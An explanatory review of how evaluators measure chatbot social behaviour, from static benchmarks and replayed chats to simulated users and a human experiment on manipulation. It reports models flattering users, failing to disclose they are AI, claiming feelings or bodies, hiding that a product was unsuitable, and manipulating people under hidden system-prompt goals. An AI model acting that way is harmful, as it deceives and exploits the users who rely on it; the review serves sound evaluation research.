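The researchers wanted prompts that real people had typed, so they started with 1.4 million English messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They looked for messages where ChatGPT's reply broke the code. Running a top model on every message would have cost too much, so a small model filtered them first and stronger models judged the ones it kept. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 322 opening messages. They added 647 more by having models rewrite messages that had narrowly failed to qualify.

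Next, they collected replies from three older models to all 969 messages. Whenever at least one of these models broke a rule, that rule became a check for that message, which gave 3,147 checks in total. A model's violation rate is the share of these checks it fails. Because every check covers a rule that an older model broke when replying to the same message, a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of a chatbot's everyday replies break the code.

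The researchers released the benchmark in May 2026 with results for 22 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the lowest violation rate, at 27%. Two Claude Opus models from Anthropic were close to 31%, while the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen were around 60%. By September, xAI's Grok-4.7 had the lowest rate, at 13.8%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 19.2%. Letting a model reason for longer before it answered made no difference. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 30.8% and 31.6% at every setting.

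The overall rate can hide a failing that has got worse. Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better overall than its predecessor, but it failed 16 points more often to disclose that it was an AI when a user seemed to take it for a person. Grok-4.7, the best model overall, still failed 53% of those checks.

Claude Opus 4.6, the main judge, had also helped select the messages. Replacing it with judges from OpenAI and Google hardly changed the ranking of the models. The Spearman correlation between the rankings, which equals 1 when they are identical, was at least 0.96.

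The rewritten messages are more doubtful. Huang and colleagues showed seven people pairs of messages and asked which one a real user had written. For the rewrites in the benchmark, people picked correctly only 29% of the time. The researchers concluded that people could not tell the messages apart, but guessing would have given 50%. A result so far below that suggests that the rewrites do differ from real messages, in a way that makes them look more authentic. Models' overall rates on the two kinds of message still correlated closely (0.92).

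### Giving the model a user's past

All of these prompts reach the model as if from a stranger, but many chatbots keep notes on their users. A static test can include such notes in the conversation history.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real chat histories from 38 students at American colleges. For two weeks, the students took their everyday questions to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten quarrels adapted from Reddit posts. In every case, other Reddit users had blamed the person who wrote the post. Each model answered first without any chat history or profile, then with a student's full chat history, and then with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student that a model had extracted from the chats.

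The study separates two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy means excessively flattering the user's self-image. In this test, a reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. Perspective sycophancy means excessively mirroring the user's point of view, for instance by explaining immigration policy in conservative terms to a conservative. A model can do that without praising the user or agreeing with anything they said.

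Agreement sycophancy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | No context | Change with full chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Without context, Gemini was the least sycophantic of the five models. With context, its rate rises 45 points to about 75%, the second highest after GPT-4.1 Mini, and GPT-5.1 becomes the least sycophantic. An evaluator who tested only with bare prompts would have picked the wrong model for a product with a memory feature.

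The profile's effect may come mainly from the accompanying instruction to personalise the reply. The full histories contained everything the profile was made from but came without that instruction, and they had much smaller effects on Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini. An evaluator could separate the instruction's effect from the profile's by giving the model the same instruction with an empty profile.

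Some models became more sycophantic even when the history had nothing to do with the user. As a control, Jain and colleagues joined ChatGPT-generated conversations about facts and writing tasks until they matched the length of a student's history. With this synthetic context, agreement sycophancy rose by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. For Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, the rise was about as large as with real histories. The synthetic conversations contained no personal details, so the models cannot have been adapting to the user.

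The researchers found this surprising, and their experiment does not explain it. The length of the text may have been the cause. Llama produced gibberish after some of the long histories, including 55% of the synthetic ones. The researchers excluded those cases, but length may have had a milder effect on the rest. It is also possible that the synthetic conversations show an assistant doing whatever the user asks, and that the model tends to continue the pattern. Either way, an evaluator who adds real histories to a test also needs irrelevant ones of the same length, to measure how much of a change comes from information about the user.

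Perspective sycophancy followed a different pattern. For ten political topics, the students compared two explanations of a policy, one written with their chat history and one without, and rated how closely each matched their own views. For the two models in this part of the study, the history alone made no significant difference. But when the model could infer the student's politics from the history very accurately, the match was a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale than when the model made no guess.

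The study used ten quarrels and 38 students, which is a small sample for precise figures. The researchers had to build their own memory profiles because companies do not disclose how theirs work. GPT-5.1's results show that a model can receive a user's history without becoming more agreeable.

### The app around the model

Companies also wrap their models in instructions and software of their own. Most evaluators bypass these by using the API, a channel that lets developers connect their programs directly to a model. According to an earlier review that Peters co-wrote, 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy tested models mainly in this way. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, put the same ELEPHANT prompts to four chatbots through the API and through the website that the public uses. The table gives the share of sycophantic results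 across all four forms:

| Chatbot | API | Public website |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four were more sycophantic on the website. DeepSeek was less sycophantic there and moved from last place to second, mainly because it cleared both parties to a quarrel in 82% of pairs through the API but only 43% on the website. The study cannot show which part of the product caused the differences. Companies also change their products without notice, so the figures describe the chatbots as they were when tested.

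Klem and Peters sent each prompt to the websites three times, which also shows how repeatable such tests are. For the validation, indirectness and framing measures, the judge gave all three replies the same label in only 76% of cases. But when the researchers compared the website with the API separately for each round, 15 of the 16 comparisons led to the same conclusion in all three rounds. A rate over a thousand prompts is fairly stable if the conditions stay the same, even though a single reply is weak evidence about a chatbot.

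### Replaying recorded conversations

A static test can also cover replies after the opening message. Huang and colleagues picked 229 WildChat conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply had followed the code and a later one had broken it. At each turn, they gave the model the real conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. They have kept these conversations private so that developers cannot train on them.

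Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again had the lowest violation rates, which is evidence that they had not merely learned to handle the public messages. Across the 15 models that took both tests, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.73. The six best models on opening messages stayed in the same order relative to one another, but other models overtook some of them. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth to 11th and 14th, largely because the two Claude models flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more often in later turns, which their results on opening messages had predicted poorly.

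Failure rates were higher in these conversations. Grok-4.7 failed 20% of the checks, compared with 14% on opening messages. Part of the rise comes from the scoring, because a model failed a check if any of its replies broke the rule. If a model has an independent 10% chance of breaking a rule in each reply, it will break the rule at least once in 27% of three-reply conversations (1 − 0.9³), even though it behaves no worse in later turns.

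Cheng and colleagues used replay to check whether real products were as sycophantic as the chatbot in their live experiment, which was GPT-4o instructed to side with the user. They gave the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 the recorded chats up to each turn. Both models endorsed the user's actions at rates close to those of the sycophantic chatbot. A test using only opening messages could not have measured this behaviour later in a conversation.

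But a replay still uses fixed histories, in which the user was answering a different chatbot. It can measure how Grok responds to an angry user, but not how often Grok's own replies would have made users angry.

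## Adding a simulated user and checking it against real ones

Unlike a recorded user, a simulated user can react to the model under test, so the evaluator can see how often the model's replies make the user angry. In the pair score, r is the model's rate of showing a trait after a given history. Replacing real users with a simulated one doesn't change r, but it can change which histories occur. If the simulated user reacts differently from real users, the score can be too high or too low.

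### Building a simulated user

The system prompt for a simulated user usually contains a persona (who the person is and how they write), a goal, and some facts that the tested model doesn't have. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, write the chance of the user's next message as

U(next message given I, S and H)

where I is the user's private information, S is their style, and H is the conversation so far. The tested model sees only H and the new message. The difference in knowledge gives the two sides something to talk about, because a model that had all of I could finish the task in one reply.

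*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives its simulated user a persona and a hidden goal of steering the conversation towards situations where the tested model might do harm. The researchers tried six models in this role, chose Claude Sonnet 5, and kept it and its prompts the same for every tested model. This makes the comparison fair, but any quirk in how Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user affects all the results.

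The evaluator also needs a stopping rule. ImpactBench allows at most six turns. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) made their simulated users continue until the fourth turn, then let them leave at any point, and cut off every conversation after the tenth.

When conversations differ in length, the score depends on how the evaluator adds them up. Suppose one simulated user leaves satisfied after two replies, neither of them sycophantic, and another argues for eight replies, four of them sycophantic. The same two conversations give three scores:

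| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all replies | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Share of conversations with at least one sycophantic reply | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Average of each conversation's own share | (0% + 50%) / 2 | 25% |

The first score gives long conversations more weight, and the second rises with length, as it did with the replayed conversations. Giving every conversation the same number of turns removes the unequal weighting, but it keeps simulated users in conversations that real users would have left.

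Some tests score the course of the conversation instead of counting replies. In *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a test of empathy, the simulated user has a persona card that lists key memories and needs. An LLM judge checks whether the tested model's replies help the user understand their situation, feel accepted, and feel able to act. Another model, the director, can have the user reveal a memory, change the pace or end the conversation.

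EMPA gives more credit for progress on the needs that matter most to the user. Suppose a user's needs are 3 for understanding, 4 for acceptance and 0 for help with acting. Treating these numbers as a vector and dividing by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0. A reply that makes 2 points of progress on acceptance scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, while 2 points on acting score 0. The weights change as the judge updates the needs. To succeed, the model must accumulate enough of this weighted progress and either bring the needs close to zero or keep working on the right ones.

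To check that the score responds to the persona, Zhang and colleagues took 251 replies that suited their users and reversed the users' priorities without changing the text. The score fell in 72.5% of cases, though some of the fall probably follows from the formula, because the users' needs determine its weights. They also replaced 98 replies with platitudes, slogans or psychological jargon, and the score fell in 81.6% of cases. These results are good signs that the score depends on more than emotional language, but they don't show that a real person with these needs would have felt better.

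### A test of how human a chatbot acts

Lujain Ibrahim, who led the critique of static tests, also worked with Google DeepMind on a test that uses simulated users. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured 14 behaviours that may lead users to attribute human qualities to a chatbot. They fall into four categories:

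| Category | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Personhood | Claims to be sentient, to have a personal history or to have relationships; use of "I" and similar pronouns |
| Internal states | Claims to have desires, emotions or agency |
| Physical embodiment | Claims to have a body, to move or to have senses |
| Relationship-building | Empathy, validation, relating to the user's experience, references to a friendship or romance with the user |

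For each category, the researchers wrote 30 opening questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" They then had a model adapt each of the 120 questions to eight scenarios, two in each of four domains (friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning), which produced 960 opening messages. For example, a user planning a nostalgic trip or a user with burnout might ask the question about childhood.

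Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user, with instructions to write briefly, keep to its opening question, and avoid flattering the chatbot. From each opening message, it held a five-turn conversation with each of Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. This gave 4,800 replies per model. A simple count measured pronoun use. For the other 13 behaviours, three LLM judges labelled each reply three times, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two judges found it.

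The four models had similar profiles. All of them validated the user's feelings or opinions in more than half their replies, and claims to have a body were much rarer. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in friendship and life coaching.

To check the simulated user, the researchers had crowdworkers rate how human each side of 290 conversations seemed. The simulated user scored 4.46 out of 5 and the tested models 3.47. But a message may seem human even if few real users would send it at that point. In a smaller check, the researchers changed the model that played the user, and then its persona. The frequencies of individual behaviours changed, but the order of the four categories stayed the same.

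They also ran an experiment with 1,101 people, who each talked for 10 to 20 minutes to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They instructed one version to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. People rated the first version as more human-like, at 4 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for the second. They also described it in more human terms when they wrote a short paragraph about it.

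This is better validation than most simulated tests have, because it links the scores to what real users perceived. But the two versions were deliberately very different, so the experiment can't show whether users would notice the smaller differences between ordinary models. It also doesn't show that real users prompt these behaviours as often as the simulated user did.

### When a behaviour first appears

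For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in turns 2 to 5. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as evidence that such behaviours need a multi-turn test. Chance alone can produce this figure, so it doesn't show that the behaviours develop during conversation.

Suppose a model claims to have feelings in 10% of its replies, at every turn and regardless of what came before. The chance that it does so at least once in five turns is

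1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The claim comes in the first reply in 10% of conversations and appears later in another 31%. So in 76% of the conversations that contain the claim, it first appears after turn one, although nothing has developed. Other constant rates give similar results:

| Chance in each reply | Conversations that show the behaviour | Share of these where it first appears after turn one |
|---|---|---|
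| 1% | 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 41% | 76% |
| 30% | 83% | 64% |
| 50% | 97% | 48% |

If a behaviour occurs at a constant rate below about 48%, most of its first appearances come after turn one. Only validation and first-person pronouns occurred in more than half the replies of all four models, so most of the other behaviours would usually first appear after turn one even if their rates stayed constant.

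If the rate is constant, an evaluator could find a rare behaviour just as well by sending five times as many opening messages as by running five-turn conversations. To show that a behaviour builds up, the evaluator should compare how often it occurs in fifth replies and in first replies, counting every occurrence instead of only the first in each conversation.

### Whether one reply leads to the next

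Ibrahim and colleagues have a second analysis that bears more directly on this. For each pair of categories A and B, they calculated

P(B in the next reply, given A in this one) − P(B in the next reply)

Human-like behaviour of any category made further human-like behaviour more likely in the next reply. The difference would be about zero if earlier replies had no influence and all conversations were alike. The effect was strongest for the rarer categories, internal states and physical embodiment. The researchers suggest that one such behaviour may set a pattern for the rest of the conversation.

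However, they pooled conversations that were not alike. Suppose half the conversations are about friendship, where 40% of replies show a behaviour, and half are about travel, where 10% do, and no reply affects the next. Overall, 25% of replies show the behaviour. But a reply that shows it probably comes from a conversation about friendship, so the chance that the next one also shows it is

(0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.25 = 34%

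After a reply without the behaviour, the chance is only 22%. The difference comes entirely from mixing the two subjects.

The study had this kind of mixture, since its rates varied with the domain. The opening questions also targeted different categories, and the simulated user had instructions to keep to its question. If it opened by asking about the chatbot's body and kept asking, claims about a body would cluster, which could explain why the effect was strongest for the rarer categories. Repeating the analysis separately for each model and opening message would remove much of the problem. An experiment would be a cleaner test. Researchers would write two versions of the model's last reply in a conversation, one with the behaviour and one without, add the same user message to both, and compare what the model says next.

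In a related experiment, *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) controlled how personal the user's messages were. Some simulated users opened up gradually, some confided their fears from the start, and some never went beyond public facts about themselves. The researchers then added the same message to different conversation histories and compared the replies of four models on 26 measures, including those of Ibrahim and colleagues. Of 832 comparisons, 119 (14%) showed a significant difference, after a correction that limits false positives to about 5% of the differences found. History most often affected whether the model accepted or questioned the user's account, which differed in 18 of 32 comparisons.

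In one conversation, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about having panic attacks during a project and then talked only about schedules and requirements for several turns. When the user mentioned having to find the project's marking criteria, the model advised the user on what to do if searching for them set off another attack. In a conversation where the user had not mentioned panic attacks, it offered only scheduling advice.

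This is stronger evidence that history matters, because the final message was the same and only the history differed. It doesn't confirm that one human-like reply leads to another, since the users had also said different things. If a user mentioned panic attacks earlier, the model's later replies may differ simply because that information is relevant. Either way, a simulated user who confides too much or too little can change the replies being scored, even many turns later.

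### How simulated users differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. The simulated users and the people all played customers who wanted something from an airline's or a shop's AI agent. Three separate groups of people each worked through all 165 tasks. The agent was the same throughout, so differences between conversations came from the users.

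The researchers counted features of the users' messages, such as how often they were polite, and compared each simulated rate M with the human rate H using the Dice formula:

Dice = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) / (M + H)

If simulated users are polite in 0.30 of their messages and people in 0.10, the score is 100 × 2 × 0.10 / 0.40 = 50. Equal rates score 100. Applied to some of the published rates for GPT-4o, the formula gives:

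| Feature of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Switches to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The formula depends only on the ratio, so 3% against 1% scores as badly as 30% against 10%. It also doesn't show whether the simulated or the real rate is higher. Because it compares averages, a simulator whose users are all moderately polite can match a population in which some people are very polite and others are rude.

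Zhou and colleagues combined the scores into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six parts. Four cover behaviour: style, how much information users give at once, how they seek clarification, and how they react to errors. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real users on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings they give it. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. It scored 88 on reactions to errors, compared with 94 for people, but only 45 on style, compared with 87. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

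Most simulated users were too easy to deal with. They gave all the details at once, whereas a person might just say they needed help with a return. When the agent made a mistake, the simulated users politely tried something else, while people complained. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined closely as a rater, also rated the agent much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again.

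Telling the simulator about these faults didn't help overall. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

In customer service tests, an easy simulated user makes the agent look better. For social traits, the bias could go either way. A simulated user who rarely insists gives a sycophantic model few chances to give in, so the test may underestimate sycophancy. One who confides a lot may draw out more reassurance than real users would, so the test may overestimate sycophancy. An evaluator therefore can't correct the result by subtracting a fixed amount.

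Liu and colleagues found that simulated users had similar faults in everyday chatbot conversations. They took about 1,000 real conversations from 16 domains, including mental health, job applications and songwriting, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. GPT-4o mini wrote 418 when told only to act as a human user, and GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona wrote 2,102. Simulated users also praised the chatbot more, expressed more joy and gave more personal details.

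More detailed personas made this last problem worse. Liu and colleagues measured how much simulated users differed from real ones in the personal information they revealed, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Using a persona written for the task, such as someone newly diagnosed with diabetes, raised the difference from 58 to 92 for GPT-5.2 and from 50 to 78 for GPT-4o mini. The models seem to treat the persona's details as things to mention, whereas a real patient may ask about diet without mentioning the diagnosis.

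UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came closest to people on most of these measures, with a distance of 23 for personal information. It had an advantage because its training data came from one of the two collections that supplied the real conversations. On Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, UserLM reached an index of only 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, so a simulator that is realistic in one setting may fail in another.

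A simulated user may also represent some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used retail tasks from the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users were the poorest substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing only the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points, enough to reverse the ranking of two agents with similar scores.

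### Where simulated users worked

The SimulatorArena study gives more encouraging results. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine models to get help with a maths problem or to write a document, such as an email or blog post. The participants rated each conversation from 1 to 10. Simulated users then did the same tasks, and an LLM judge rated those conversations.

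Simulators with only basic instructions had the usual faults. In maths tutoring, they wrote 88 words per message, compared with 16 for people. The researchers then gave each simulator a profile of a real user, including details such as message length and how the user gave feedback. With the best type of profile, messages shrank to 24 words, and the Spearman correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, while one with a person cost more than five dollars.

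These results look better than those of Zhou and colleagues mainly because the two studies used different criteria. Dou and colleagues tested whether simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as people did. A simulator that rates every model two points too high can still get the order right, but it would score worse on Zhou and colleagues' index, which measures how closely simulated users write and rate as people do. The tasks differ too. A customer-service agent often has to get information out of an impatient customer, so a simulator that volunteers everything removes most of the difficulty, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem doesn't depend on how politely the student asks about it.

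The profiles also gave the simulators unusual help, because the researchers extracted them from the same conversations that the simulators were supposed to reproduce. If a student complained a lot because the tutor was poor, the profile carries some information about the tutor as well as the student. Zhou and colleagues' simulators had no such record to imitate.

The correlation of 0.70 for writing is good evidence that simulated users can spot a weak model, but weaker evidence that they can rank the good ones. Dou and colleagues calculated it over 27 groups, one for each combination of nine models and three types of document. People rated two Phi-3 models lower than the rest and the other seven about equally. A simulator that put the six Phi-3 groups at the bottom and ordered the other 21 at random would have a correlation of about 0.52.

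### From rankings to effects on people

An evaluator often wants more than a ranking, for example how often users will believe a wrong answer. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared several open models with people from an earlier experiment, who had read the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The questions came from five subject areas, and the AI sounded confident, moderately sure or doubtful, giving 15 conditions.

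Qwen 72B ordered the 15 conditions much as people did, with a correlation of 0.87, but its rates of reliance were wrong by 31 percentage points on average. A high correlation can therefore occur alongside large errors in the rates. The most accurate model, Mistral Small, was wrong by 22.5 points. It also estimated the differences between subjects, such as maths and law, with an average error of 8.3 points. Assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an error of only 4.6. All these models are far behind today's best, and the task was a single decision instead of a conversation, so these results are weak evidence about current simulators.

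Evaluators also use simulated users to learn what would happen if they changed the chatbot. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment with simulated users, in 2,000 conversations, and with 290 people. Users either negotiated a job offer with an AI hiring manager or dealt with an AI that had a reason to hide something. The researchers varied five traits of the AI, including its warmth and transparency (letting the user see some of its reasoning).

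In the simulated job negotiations, the user's personality mattered most. Outgoing users had warmer conversations, and agreeable ones got worse deals. With real people, the AI's traits mattered more, especially transparency. In another scenario, an AI sales agent had a reason to hide that a product was unsuitable. An LLM judge found that transparency made the agent less truthful in simulation but more truthful with real people. The people themselves found that it made the agent less truthful.

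The difference between simulated and real users in the effect of personality is less certain. The researchers instructed half the simulated users to be disagreeable, but only 25 of the 290 people scored low on agreeableness, so the experiment with people could hardly have detected a strong effect of that trait. The statistical method also ranks effects by size without testing whether each one is significant. The shortage of disagreeable people doesn't affect the results for transparency, because the researchers assigned transparency in both experiments.

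Simulated users can also miss a failure that affects people's health. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they normally would. The people using the models often left out symptoms the model needed, or failed to recognise the right suggestion among several. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

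One remedy is to train the simulator on data from people doing the same task. Chang and colleagues used part of ChatBench, a dataset of 7,336 conversations about exam questions. Training raised the correlation between the simulator's results and those of real pairs by 0.22 to 0.26 on questions left out of the training data. The method still requires a large study of people first, so it suits evaluators who will run the same kind of test many times.

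### A checking routine

Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full test with simulated users and a smaller part of it with people. An evaluator of social traits could do this as follows:

1. Write down the conclusion that the simulated test should support. It might be a ranking of models, a rate, the effect of a design change or an effect on users. Agreement on one of these doesn't establish agreement on another.
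2. Recruit people from the group that the conclusion is about, and have them talk to some of the same models. Include every domain, and both easy and difficult situations. If the simulator needs adjusting, use one set of conversations to adjust it and another to check it.
3. Compare the user behaviours that could bring out the trait. For sycophancy, these include how often users insist, complain or ask for reassurance. Report each one separately, because a good average can hide a large error in the behaviour that matters most.
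4. Compare the conclusions themselves. Two groups of people will also differ somewhat, so use the difference between them as the standard for a good match. The simulator should also do better than a trivial guess, such as that a design change has no effect.
5. Repeat the simulated test with another model playing the user and with a different stopping rule. If the conclusion changes, it depends on the simulator as well as on the models being tested.
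6. If the simulator passes, use it for similar models, tasks and users, and check it again when any of these changes. If it fails, it can still find conversations in which a model behaves badly, but the evaluator needs people to estimate how common they are.

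## Running an experiment with people: the case of manipulation

Only an experiment with people can show whether a chatbot's attempts to manipulate them work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured both the attempts and their effects for one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health.

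### Attempts and effects

The researchers use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers facts and reasons that the person can weigh. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

On this definition, manipulation can do two kinds of harm. The attempt itself is a process harm, even if it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's ability to decide for themselves. An outcome harm occurs when the attempt leads the person to believe or do something against their own interests. Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity, which is how often the model's replies contain manipulative tactics, as a proxy for process harm. Their proxy for outcome harm was efficacy, which is how much more often people change their beliefs or behaviour than a comparison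 group does.

If propensity predicted efficacy, developers could count manipulative replies and run fewer experiments with people.

### Two kinds of steering and a set of cards

The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the people to each of three conditions. Under explicit steering, they used the system prompt to give the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and to instruct it to use specific manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, they gave the model a hidden goal but did not instruct it to manipulate, and they instructed it not to deceive the person or invent information. In both conditions, the person and the model exchanged at least five messages each. People in the control condition turned over cards with short arguments instead of talking to an AI.

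Explicit steering represents the threat of someone deliberately setting up a chatbot to manipulate people, while non-explicit steering represents the threat of a prompt that looks harmless because it only states a goal.

The cards were one-sided too. In finance, for instance, three cards praised one fund and three criticised the other. The experiment therefore measures whether the AI changes more minds than one-sided cards do. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a trial with 233 people in which the control was a neutral AI agent. People who interacted with a manipulative agent shifted towards harmful options more than those with the neutral one. An evaluator can't compare the effect sizes in the two studies, because a neutral agent sets a lower baseline than persuasive cards do.

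### Measuring belief and behaviour

Each subject had its own cover story, a question about belief and two opportunities to act:

| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | Local non-profits are partners in the study | People are trying out an investment platform | People are trying out a health platform |
| Belief | Support for a policy, such as police use of facial recognition | How to split $1,000 of pretend money between a safe and a risky fund | Preference between two food supplements |
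| Commitment in principle | Sign a petition | Consult a financial adviser | Consult a health adviser |
| Commitment of money | Donate part of a bonus | Stake an extra bonus on the chosen split | Give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

People stated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation or the cards. If they started on the opposite side from the model or the cards, their belief counted as flipped when it crossed the midpoint. If they started on the same side, or at exactly 50, it counted as strengthened when it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, if someone supports a policy at 60 and the model argues against it, a drop to 45 counts as a flip. If the model argues for the policy, the person has to reach 80 to count as strengthened.

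These cut-offs discard information. Moving from 51 to 49 counts as a flip, whereas moving from 90 to 55 counts as no change. An evaluator who has the original scores can also report the average movement in points.

The measures of behaviour partly overlap with the measures of belief. People were always shown a petition that matched their final view, and a signature counted only if the petition also matched the side that the model or the cards had taken. If the AI persuades more people, more of them see a petition that counts, so counted signatures can rise even if nobody becomes more willing to act. In finance, Akbulut and colleagues define the monetary measure simply as staking the bonus on one's final split, so it may include people who ignored the model's advice.

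### Reading the odds ratios

The researchers report each effect as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 316 people under explicit steering strengthened their belief and 328 did not. With the cards, 99 did and 489 did not. So

Odds ratio = (316 / 328) / (99 / 489) = 4.76

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 3.65 to 6.21.

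People were 2.9 times as likely to strengthen their belief with the AI (316 of 644, or 49.1%) as with the cards (99 of 588, or 16.8%), a difference of 32 percentage points. It would be wrong to conclude that the AI made them almost five times as likely to do so.

Percentage points are often more useful than odds ratios, because the same odds ratio can correspond to different numbers of people. In public policy, non-explicit steering had an odds ratio of 1.25 for petitions, a rise of 5.2 points. Explicit steering had the same odds ratio for donations, but the rise was only 2.6 points because far fewer people donated to begin with.

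The table shows the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. The odds ratio against the cards is in brackets.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: petition signed | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
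| Policy: money donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: adviser requested | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: bonus staked | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
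| Health: adviser requested | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: trial bought | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

In public policy, both AI groups differed significantly from the card group on every measure except donations. In finance, the only exception was requests for an adviser. In health, explicit steering reversed the beliefs of more people than the cards did, while non-explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of fewer people. The other differences in health were not significant.

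### Differences between subjects and countries

King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, the company's announcement of the study, that the AI was least effective on health. That is true relative to the cards, but under explicit steering, 59% of people in the health domain strengthened their belief, compared with 49% in finance, where the odds ratio was far higher. The two measures rank the domains differently because the cards strengthened 58% of beliefs in health and 17% in finance. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the health cards were unusually effective, and suggest that people may have found them more appealing because they were presented as focus group reviews, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' opinions.

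The model also seems to have performed worse on health. Under non-explicit steering, people rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in public policy, and they found it more repetitive. The researchers suspect that safety training on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its prompt. A fourth group who neither read cards nor talked to the AI would have helped to show whether the chatbot was weak or the cards were strong.

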